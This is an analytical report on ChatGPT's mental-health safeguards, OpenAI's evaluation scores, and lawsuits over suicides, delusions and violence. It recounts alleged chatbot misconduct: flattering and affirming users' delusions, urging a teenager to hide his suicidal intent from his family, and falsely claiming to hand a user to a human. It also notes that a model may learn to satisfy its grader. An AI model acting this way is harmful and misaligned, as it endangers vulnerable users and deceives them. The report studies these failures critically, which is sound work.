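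Part of the gap may come from the choice of conversations. Clinicians also agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time, and disagreement tends to make a real difference look smaller. But OpenAI used the same guides to teach the model and to track its performance, so the model may have learned to meet the grader's criteria better than it would meet a psychiatrist's, a concern that GPT-5's sycophancy scores also raised. The clinicians' figures are probably the more reliable measure of how much ChatGPT improved.

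The update also addressed long conversations. OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable on a new set of difficult ones based on real situations. In another test, the October version was safer than its predecessor and held up better as conversations got longer. OpenAI's post doesn't give the number of conversations in the new set or define "reliability".

These answers can be hard to judge, even for a reader. In one of OpenAI's examples of good behavior, a user says they prefer talking to AI over real people. The reply encourages human contact, then adds a question about what makes talking to the model feel easier or better. Platformer objected that the question keeps the conversation going by inviting a compliment. A therapist might ask much the same question to learn what is missing from the person's friendships, but a therapy session ends after an hour, while a chat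 can continue.

Alongside the update, OpenAI made the Model Spec more explicit that models should support users' real relationships, avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to distress, and pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk. OpenAI also made its new tests for delusions, mania and emotional reliance standard for later models, which helps because such rules have little effect unless training and tests enforce them.

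### Routing, reminders and alerts

Some of OpenAI's other safeguards work outside the fast model. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would send some sensitive conversations to reasoning models, such as when its router detected signs of acute distress. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), OpenAI argued that GPT-5's reasoning model applied safety guidelines more consistently.

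Scores that OpenAI published in November support that argument for September, but only partly for the months that followed:

| Share of acceptable replies in OpenAI's tests | GPT-5 reasoning model | Fast model, 15 August | Fast model, 3 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusions, psychosis and mania | 46.6% | 25.1% | 94.4% |
| Emotional reliance | 81.2% | 68.8% | 98.6% |
| Suicidal or self-harm intent | 95.9% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
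| Requests for self-harm instructions | 97.9% | 85.8% | 94.3% |

In September, the reasoning model was the better choice in every row. From 3 October, it was still better for self-harm, but switching a person with delusions to it from the fast model would have made a bad reply far more likely. OpenAI may have changed the destination by then, since its October post mentions moving sensitive conversations from other models to "safer models" without naming them. An update that changes which model is safer can leave a router sending people to the wrong one.

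Routing also depends on detecting distress. It should work well for someone who states an intention plainly and less well for someone whose condition shows only across dozens of messages. False alarms do little harm, though they may slow the answer.

In August 2025, OpenAI introduced break reminders for long ChatGPT sessions and admitted in the same post that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. The reminders might help someone who has lost track of time, but if a user takes a break and returns to the same chat, all the earlier messages are still there. OpenAI has reported no evidence on whether the reminders change how people use ChatGPT.

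The parental controls that followed that autumn can alert a parent when OpenAI detects signs of acute distress in a linked teenager's account. Only this safeguard brings in another person automatically, which may be its main advantage, since it doesn't rely on the model to persuade anyone. But a false alarm does more harm than with routing, and a teenager who knows about the alerts may stop confiding in ChatGPT or use an account that isn't linked. The alerts don't cover adults, but in August 2025 OpenAI was considering an option for them that would let ChatGPT contact a person the user had chosen in advance.

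#### Carrying warnings between chats

In May 2026, OpenAI addressed the problem of separate chats with "safety summaries". Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes these as short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of danger. The notes could supply information that ordinary memory may leave out. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

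In OpenAI's tests of risk that emerged over several chats, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. Within a single long conversation, related changes to training improved them by 50% and 16%, respectively. The company didn't publish the underlying rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90%, or only from 20% to 30%, which would leave most responses unsafe.

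The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score matters because an error in a summary may carry over into later, unrelated chats. The system covers only self-harm and harm to others, not a growing delusion that threatens nobody.

### Tests of whole conversations

Fixed test conversations are seriously limited because the simulated user can't react to what the model writes. In March 2026, with the *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), OpenAI began publishing results from conversations in which another program plays a vulnerable user and adapts to each reply. The score is the share of the model's messages across the whole conversation that comply with OpenAI's policies.

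The scores for self-harm show how much the results depend on the version of the test:

| Model | Card of March 2026 | Card of May 2026 | Card of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 84.5% | 84.2% | |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 92.0% | 97.6% | |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 91.1% | 92.4% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | | 91.3% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | | | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | | | 96.7% |
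| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | | | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August version | | | 91.1% |

GPT-5.3 Instant's safety score was about ten points lower in August than in May, probably because OpenAI changed the test or tested a later version of the model, so only scores in the same column are comparable. In the August column, scores rose sharply with the June update and then partly fell back. The share of messages that broke the rules tripled, from 3.3% with that update to 9.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

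The reasoning models varied just as much. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports self-harm scores of 97.7% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, 86.8% for GPT-5.5 and 85.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in conversations about mental-health symptoms, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.1% and GPT-5.5 only 82.0%. Safety in one kind of crisis evidently doesn't guarantee safety in another. OpenAI published these results without commenting on them.

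OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol in serious cases where the danger comes from the wider context rather than an explicit request.

#### Why 99% is less reassuring than it sounds

Because the score counts messages, it looks better than a user's experience of a whole conversation. If a model complies 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that 50 replies in a row are all acceptable is

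$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$$

or about 60%. At 96.7%, the score of the June update, it is 19%, and at the August score of GPT-5.6 Sol it is about half of one percent. These are results for deliberately difficult conversations, so they don't describe ordinary use.

Errors probably aren't independent, however. At 99%, a conversation of 50 replies contains half a bad reply on average, so at most half of such conversations can contain any. At the other extreme, all the bad replies could fall in 1% of conversations, leaving the other 99% faultless. If one bad reply makes the next more likely, the share of faultless conversations lies somewhere between the 60% expected from independent errors and 99%. Most users would then be better off, but the few in the bad conversations would be worse off, receiving one harmful reply after another. The published score would be the same in all these cases. The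 share of conversations with at least one bad reply would help distinguish them, and OpenAI must be able to calculate it from the same data.

Small test sets are another problem. In tests of how models treat users under 18, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 80.8% on eating disorders and the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant scored only 63.5%, but OpenAI reported no statistically significant difference between the models. If a 17-point gap could be due to chance, the test probably contained too few conversations to reliably detect a serious decline.

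#### When offline and online results disagree

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in August despite its lower self-harm score. It had done the same in March with GPT-5.3 Instant, which also scored worse than its predecessor on self-harm. OpenAI defended both releases with online experiments, and in March it promised to investigate why those experiments disagreed with the offline tests. It repeated the promise in May with GPT-5.5 Instant, whose decline on emotional reliance wasn't statistically significant. The August card, published five months after the first promise, doesn't explain the disagreement.

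OpenAI explained in November 2025 that its online measurements have wide margins of error because bad replies in sensitive situations are rare and its A/B tests are small. In the offline test of delusions, psychosis and mania, 11.7% of GPT-5.1 Instant's replies were bad, compared with 5.6% for the October version, while the online measurements suggested a slight improvement, with low confidence. Conflicting results like these let OpenAI rely on whichever test favors a launch. A rule set in advance for how large an online test must be to outweigh an offline decline would prevent this.

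OpenAI has a promising way to test a new model on real conversations without exposing users to it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it took past conversations between users and GPT-5.5, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and graded the result. OpenAI predicted that the share of replies breaking its mental-health rules would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. But GPT-5.5 had written all the earlier replies, so the method can't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol would have steered the user in a more harmful direction over 200 messages.

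### What independent tests add

In November 2025, Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates technology for families, and a Stanford laboratory published a test in which people posing as teenagers talked to ChatGPT and three competing chatbots. The chatbots handled explicit mentions of self-harm fairly well in short exchanges but missed warning signs scattered through longer ones. This finding agrees with OpenAI's admission three months earlier. The testers judged all four chatbots unsafe for teenagers seeking mental health support. However, the test doesn't provide a failure rate, and people posing briefly as teenagers can't reproduce months of real conversations and memories.

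Research on delusions at the City University of New York, King's College London and Transluce found progress in newer models. This is more encouraging because it is consistent with the higher scores in OpenAI's own tests. But a comparison of models can't show how often the better ones fail people who are actually ill.

Researchers led by the Icahn School of Medicine in New York found that ChatGPT Health, a tool for medical questions that OpenAI launched in January 2026, triggered suicide-crisis alerts inconsistently, even when the user described a specific plan for self-harm, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases*. They tested each medical scenario in 16 variations, changing details such as the patient's race or whether the patient played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health is a separate tool, so the result may not apply to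 ordinary chats, but it suggests that strengthening safeguards in long conversations wouldn't be enough on its own.

Simulated tests may also make chatbots look more dangerous than they are. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Simulations* that most safety tests for mental-health chatbots use small sets of invented conversations whose relation to real use is unknown. They found far higher failure rates in simulated tests than in 20,000 real conversations. This strengthens the case for releasing GPT-5.6 Sol despite its decline in offline tests.

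Four of the six authors work at Slingshot AI, a company with its own mental-health chatbot, so they have an interest in that conclusion. A low average also can't rule out rare disasters. If a catastrophic failure occurs in one conversation out of 10,000, a sample of 20,000 would contain about two, and a reviewer could easily overlook them. If hundreds of millions of users each had just one conversation, the same rate would mean tens of thousands of catastrophic failures. The most useful figure would be the failure rate in real conversations of different lengths, which only OpenAI has the data to calculate.

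## What the lawsuits claim about OpenAI's updates and launches

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. That same day, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. By the end of October 2026, plaintiffs had filed at least 27 suits blaming ChatGPT for deaths, psychological harm or violence. Many concern GPT-4o, and the plaintiffs attribute the harm to OpenAI's decisions about tests, rules and release dates.

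The accounts in these lawsuits are allegations unless OpenAI has admitted them or a court has found them true. The plaintiffs' lawyers selected the chat excerpts in the complaints from much longer conversations.

### The main cases

Edelson PC's amended complaint in *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc.* gives the most detailed account. The Raines' son Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, and by late fall he was confiding in it about his anxiety. His parents allege that it became his closest confidant, gave him information about suicide methods, urged him to hide his intentions from his family and offered to help him write a suicide note. They say he was spending nearly four hours a day with it by March 2025.

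Seven more suits followed on 6 November 2025. The plaintiffs' summaries, attached to the court order in Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), describe the suicides of Zane Shamblin (23), Amaurie Lacey (17), Joe Ceccanti (48) and Joshua Enneking, whose age they give as both 26 and 32. The other three plaintiffs, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, say that ChatGPT led them into delusions. Shamblin's parents also allege that ChatGPT told their son it was handing him over to a human when nobody was there, according to a summary by the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

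In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Both estates sued that December. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the estates allege ChatGPT reinforced Soelberg's delusions, including his belief that his mother was spying on him. Adams's case differs from the earlier ones because she wasn't the one talking to ChatGPT, so she couldn't read a warning or close the chat.

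The lawsuits filed in 2026 allege a wider range of harms. In April, an anonymous woman alleged that GPT-4o had encouraged her ex-boyfriend's delusions and helped him write false clinical-style reports about her, which he sent to her family and clients, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). In May, the family of a man killed in a mass shooting at Florida State University sued, alleging that ChatGPT had helped the gunman plan it. The parents of Sam Nelson, who died of an accidental overdose at 19, sued a day later, alleging that ChatGPT had advised him on combining drugs, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026).

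In June, Kristie Carrier sued over the death of Alice Carrier (Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026)). A California man with bipolar disorder sued in July, alleging that ChatGPT had deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). On 16 October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, announced three more suits. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide. In the others, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works say that months of conversation with ChatGPT caused psychosis.

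### Where the litigation stands

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a request to coordinate 12 of the California cases. One judge would manage the evidence and motions, though the cases could still have separate trials. OpenAI supported the request. The Raines and Adams's estate, both represented by Edelson PC, opposed it. They may have feared delay, since the order paused every case until a judge took over the group.

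The proceeding had grown to 19 suits by August, according to Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*. Adding the three suits of 16 October, another California suit filed on 27 October, the Soelberg estate's federal suit and three suits over the Florida shooting gives 27, though there may be more. The Wall Street Journal's figure of at least 13, which Digital Trends cited in October, is lower because it covers only suits over GPT-4o.

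In the federal case, OpenAI argued that Soelberg's estate shouldn't be able to sue while his mother's estate had a similar suit in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg disagreed on 13 April 2026. He reasoned that whether the model encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is a different question from whether it caused Soelberg's suicide. His ruling and Murphy's order are procedural, and neither decides whether ChatGPT was defective or caused a death.

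The suits could reveal a lot about ChatGPT's regressions. For the first eight cases alone, the plaintiffs expected to question at least 20 company employees under oath and collect terabytes of records. Those records might include the Slack messages about sycophancy in the April 2025 update, or sycophancy scores for successive versions of GPT-4o. But the public may not see them if the parties settle or the court seals the evidence.

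### Hurried testing before GPT-4o's launch

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The Raines allege that Altman moved the launch earlier to beat a Google event by one day and overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming, and that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety tests into a week. Axios' *OpenAI faces seven more suits over safety, mental health* (2025) reports that the seven November complaints also accuse OpenAI of rushing the model out with limited testing.

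Much of the evidence for the claim of haste comes from press reports and people who worked at OpenAI. One employee recalled that the company planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. The team that tests for catastrophic risks later called its review "squeezed". These accounts make the claim fairly credible. OpenAI may also have hurried later releases. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that the company had substantially reduced the time and resources it spent on safety testing.

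It is harder to show that the haste in 2024 caused the harm in 2025. OpenAI had no standard tests for delusions or emotional reliance until autumn 2025, so several more months of its planned tests might have missed both. OpenAI had also updated GPT-4o several times before Adam's last conversations. If training in early 2025 made the model more agreeable, no test in May 2024 could have detected the change.

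The Raines have better evidence that OpenAI used the wrong kind of test. In the GPT-5 system card, GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions when each test was a single question, but 73.5% in conversations with several exchanges. The Raines infer that OpenAI had checked GPT-4o almost entirely with isolated questions. Some of the drop probably reflects harder prompts rather than longer conversations. If the inference is right, a longer review with the same questions would still have produced perfect scores.

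### Looser rules on self-harm

The Raines put even more weight on changes to OpenAI's rules:

| Date | What the rules said about self-harm |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" it |
| 8 May 2024 | Let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, and do not "change or quit the conversation" |
| 12 February 2025 | Self-harm is no longer on the list of disallowed content; ChatGPT should take extra care and must not encourage or enable it |

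The Raines argue that the later rules were contradictory because ChatGPT had to keep talking about suicide without encouraging it in any way. They want OpenAI to restore what they describe as an absolute ban on such conversations.

The 2022 text covers only requests for content that promotes or depicts self-harm, and a teenager who writes that he feels hopeless isn't clearly making such a request. A flat refusal could also leave a desperate person feeling rejected. In September 2025, a group of clinicians proposed a middle course in an open letter that the Raines cite. ChatGPT would reply that it isn't human and can't give the support the person needs, then direct them to someone they trust or to 988, the American crisis line.

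The rule changes are documented, but their effect is disputed. The Raines point out that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 by April, and that his messages about self-harm increased tenfold. They attribute this to the February rules. Worsening illness, growing attachment to ChatGPT or the GPT-4o update of 27 March could also have caused the increase, and one person's history isn't enough to tell which did. OpenAI could compare thousands of similar users before and after each change, but it hasn't published such a comparison.

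### Design for engagement

The first eight suits all allege that OpenAI built GPT-4o to make people dependent on it, citing its memory, humanlike expressions of empathy, flattery, tendency to prolong conversations and constant availability. Most of these have ordinary uses, such as when ChatGPT remembers what a student is studying. The plaintiffs' case would be much stronger with evidence that OpenAI knew a feature was harming people and kept it because it increased use.

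The decision to release the April 2025 update is the closest to such evidence so far, because employees told the New York Times that usage figures had outweighed testers' objections. But Adam had died by then. The Raines also quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", but the company was describing the same April update. Altman's remark that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic would support their case better, because it also covers the March version, which was the default model during Adam's last 15 days.

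Altman has denied that OpenAI designs ChatGPT's personality to increase use. In October 2025 he wrote that a coming version would act like a friend only if users wanted it to, "not because we are usage-maxxing".

### The legal theories in plain terms

*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, describes the suits as applying familiar legal doctrines to a new situation. The most common claim is defective design. For this claim, the Raines must prove that ChatGPT had a defect and that the defect was a substantial factor in their son's death, but they don't have to prove that OpenAI was careless. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. The second test could apply to a single design choice, such as having ChatGPT continue a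 conversation about suicide, rather than to ChatGPT as a whole.

A failure-to-warn claim concerns dangers that the maker knew or could have known about. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's website carried a small notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes". That warns people about wrong answers, but not about becoming dependent on the chatbot or about safeguards that weaken over a long chat. Georgetown Law asked how OpenAI had informed the people who received answers from the withdrawn update. The company explained the problem in public posts, but someone whose delusion ChatGPT had confirmed may never have read them.

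Negligence means a failure to take reasonable care, so a negligence claim depends partly on what OpenAI could foresee. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that some harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". The testers' doubts about the April 2025 update could also support a negligence claim, but mainly for harm caused by that update.

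Some plaintiffs add more specialized claims. The four families who sued in November 2025 over suicides say OpenAI broke a California law against deliberately helping or encouraging someone to commit suicide. The requirement that the act be deliberate may make this hard to prove if ChatGPT also gave the person crisis numbers. The stalking case, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), includes a claim of negligent entrustment, which means giving something dangerous to a person who is likely to misuse it. Michael Lines, who sued in June 2026, claims in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) that OpenAI is liable for negligent undertaking, which usually means that a company took on a protective task and did it carelessly.

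Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, reports that OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the three shooting suits, arguing in part that ChatGPT isn't a product and so product liability law doesn't apply. If a court agreed, the design-defect claims that don't require proof of carelessness would probably fail, but negligence claims could continue. Nelson's parents cite a California law that prevents AI companies from escaping liability by arguing that a chatbot acted autonomously.

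### OpenAI's answers

OpenAI responded to the Raines in court on 25 November 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy but said his full chat history showed that it was "not caused by ChatGPT", according to Carrier Management (2025). The company said he had told ChatGPT that he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he started using it.

His parents' complaint partly supports this, since it quotes him saying he had been suicidal since he was about 11. Both sides therefore accept that he was vulnerable before he used ChatGPT, but they dispute whether it made his death more likely. ChatGPT could have been a substantial factor even if his earlier illness also contributed, though that illness makes the chatbot's effect harder to determine, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

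The number of cases also isn't enough to establish whether ChatGPT caused the deaths. In September 2025, Altman estimated that about 1,500 of the people who die by suicide each week had probably talked to ChatGPT about it. Many of them might have died regardless of what ChatGPT wrote. The content of each conversation and how the person's condition changed over time are better evidence.

#### Referrals to help

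OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis lines or trusted people more than 100 times. He also told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people around him and been ignored, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

The Raines say OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm. If all of these were Adam's, and each of 100 referrals answered a different one, ChatGPT referred him to help after roughly one flagged message in four. The Raines also say that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times and Adam 213 times. That gap is weaker evidence against OpenAI than it looks, because a referral to a suicide hotline is itself a mention of suicide and ChatGPT's messages are often longer than a user's.

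Both sides' accounts could be accurate. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that ChatGPT periodically suggested a crisis hotline but also discouraged Adam from telling his family about his intentions. A hundred referrals don't make up for harmful replies in between, but they do weaken the claim that ChatGPT never directed him to help.

#### Misuse and missing context

OpenAI also argues that Adam broke its terms of use and got around its safeguards by disguising his intentions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. The Raines can reply that product law covers foreseeable uses, including those a company forbids, and that it is easy to foresee a distressed teenager testing the limits.

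The disguise also can't have worked completely. The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems gave 23 messages a self-harm probability above 90% and that ChatGPT's memory recorded that Adam was 16. But they say the last photograph he sent, on the day he died, scored 0%. OpenAI could cite that score as evidence that its software didn't recognize the danger, while the family could argue that the system was defective because it judged the picture without the months of conversation before it.

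OpenAI's most persuasive objection may be that the original complaint quoted selectively. OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the quoted chats needed more context and that it had given the court the transcripts under seal. It added in December that the family wanted to keep only part of them sealed. Outsiders can't judge the dispute over context without seeing more of the transcripts, and OpenAI has asked the public to reserve judgment (*An update on our mental health-related work*, 2026).

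OpenAI has responded differently in other cases. After Nelson's parents sued, a spokesperson said their son had used an earlier version that is no longer available. This matters for the safety of today's users but doesn't settle whether the old version was defective. On the Florida shooting, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

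### Which version was in use

Adam Raine died 13 days before OpenAI began to roll out the update it later withdrew. Unless he happened to be in a small group testing an unreleased version, that update had no part in his death. The other cases with known dates also fall mostly outside the few days when it was available:

| Case | When the alleged harm occurred | Model | Could blocking the April 2025 update have prevented it? |
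|---|---|---|---|
| Raine | Died 11 April 2025 | GPT-4o | No |
| Florida State University | 17 April 2025 | Not stated | No |
| Nelson | Died in May 2025 | GPT-4o | Unlikely, since the advice allegedly began in 2024 |
| Hebert | Crisis in May 2025 | GPT-4o | Only if those days started or worsened it |
| Seven suits of November 2025 | April 2025 or later | GPT-4o | Only if those days started or worsened it |
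| Adams and Soelberg | Died in August 2025 | GPT-4o | Unlikely |
| Habib | Died 22 April 2026 | Not stated | No |

(The Hebert suit concerns a crisis at home during which GPT-4o allegedly told a man to lock himself down, Tech Observer reports.)

If a pre-launch test for sycophancy had blocked the April update, ChatGPT would have kept using the March version, which users got back on 29 April. Blocking the update would therefore have changed what users saw for less than a week, and could have prevented only harm that started or got worse in that time.

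Such harm is possible because replies from the withdrawn version remained in the chat after the rollback. If it told someone on 26 April that he had made a great discovery, that reply could have influenced the March version's answers for weeks. Chat logs could show how often this happened. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. The update was available on six of the 122 days from 1 April to 31 July. If 50 such crises had started at random over those 122 days, two or three would have started while the update was available. Ten or more would suggest that the update was unusually dangerous.

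A gate with a fixed limit on sycophancy might have prevented more harm if OpenAI had applied it to the March version, which was in use for much longer. But it would still have come too late for most of Adam's conversations. His parents say he told ChatGPT in late fall 2024 that he found the thought of suicide calming, while Hill and Valentino-DeVries date his conversations about suicide to March 2025. On either account, the problem probably began before the 27 March update.

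Nelson's case points even more clearly to GPT-4o as a whole. His parents say that ChatGPT at first refused to advise him on drugs and warned him of the risks, then began advising him after OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024. If that is accurate, his case fits the definition of a regression better than any other, because the newer model lacked a protection that the older one had. OpenAI could have checked for this before the launch by asking both models the same questions about drugs.

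Sycophancy tests would also have missed some of the alleged faults. A model can score well on giving honest feedback about business plans and still give dangerous information or falsely claim that a human is about to join the chat. Testing for the faults the Raines allege would require long conversations about self-harm and a limit on how often the model may fail. Requiring a model to pass a sycophancy test before release seems more relevant to Soelberg's case and to the suits by people who became delusional, which mainly allege that ChatGPT confirmed false beliefs.

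### Suits that may concern newer models

At least one suit almost certainly concerns a model newer than GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), Mathias began asking ChatGPT about Stoic philosophy in January 2026. His parents allege that over three months it led him toward nihilism and reinforced troubling ideas about life and death. They say that on 30 March he asked it directly about ending his life, and that he died 23 days later.

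Neither LBCI nor Tech Justice Law names the model. If Mathias was using the default model on 30 March, it was probably GPT-5.3 Instant, which OpenAI had released that month even though it did worse than its predecessor on an offline self-harm test. The case could then depend on the decision to release GPT-5.3 Instant rather than on GPT-4o's launch. Tech Justice Law nevertheless expects the suit to join the California proceeding, which it says concerns the design and deployment of GPT-4o.

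His mother says ChatGPT had 23 days to warn her. By then OpenAI offered alerts for parents, but only for linked accounts, and it is unclear whether his was linked. The family says police investigators named his long philosophical conversations with AI as a contributing factor. No court has ruled on that claim.

The suit of 27 October 2026 may also involve a newer model. A Chinese woman with epilepsy died earlier that year, and her parents allege that ChatGPT drew up a plan to reduce the medication that controlled her seizures, according to *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* (Field, 2026). They accuse OpenAI of effectively practicing medicine without a license.
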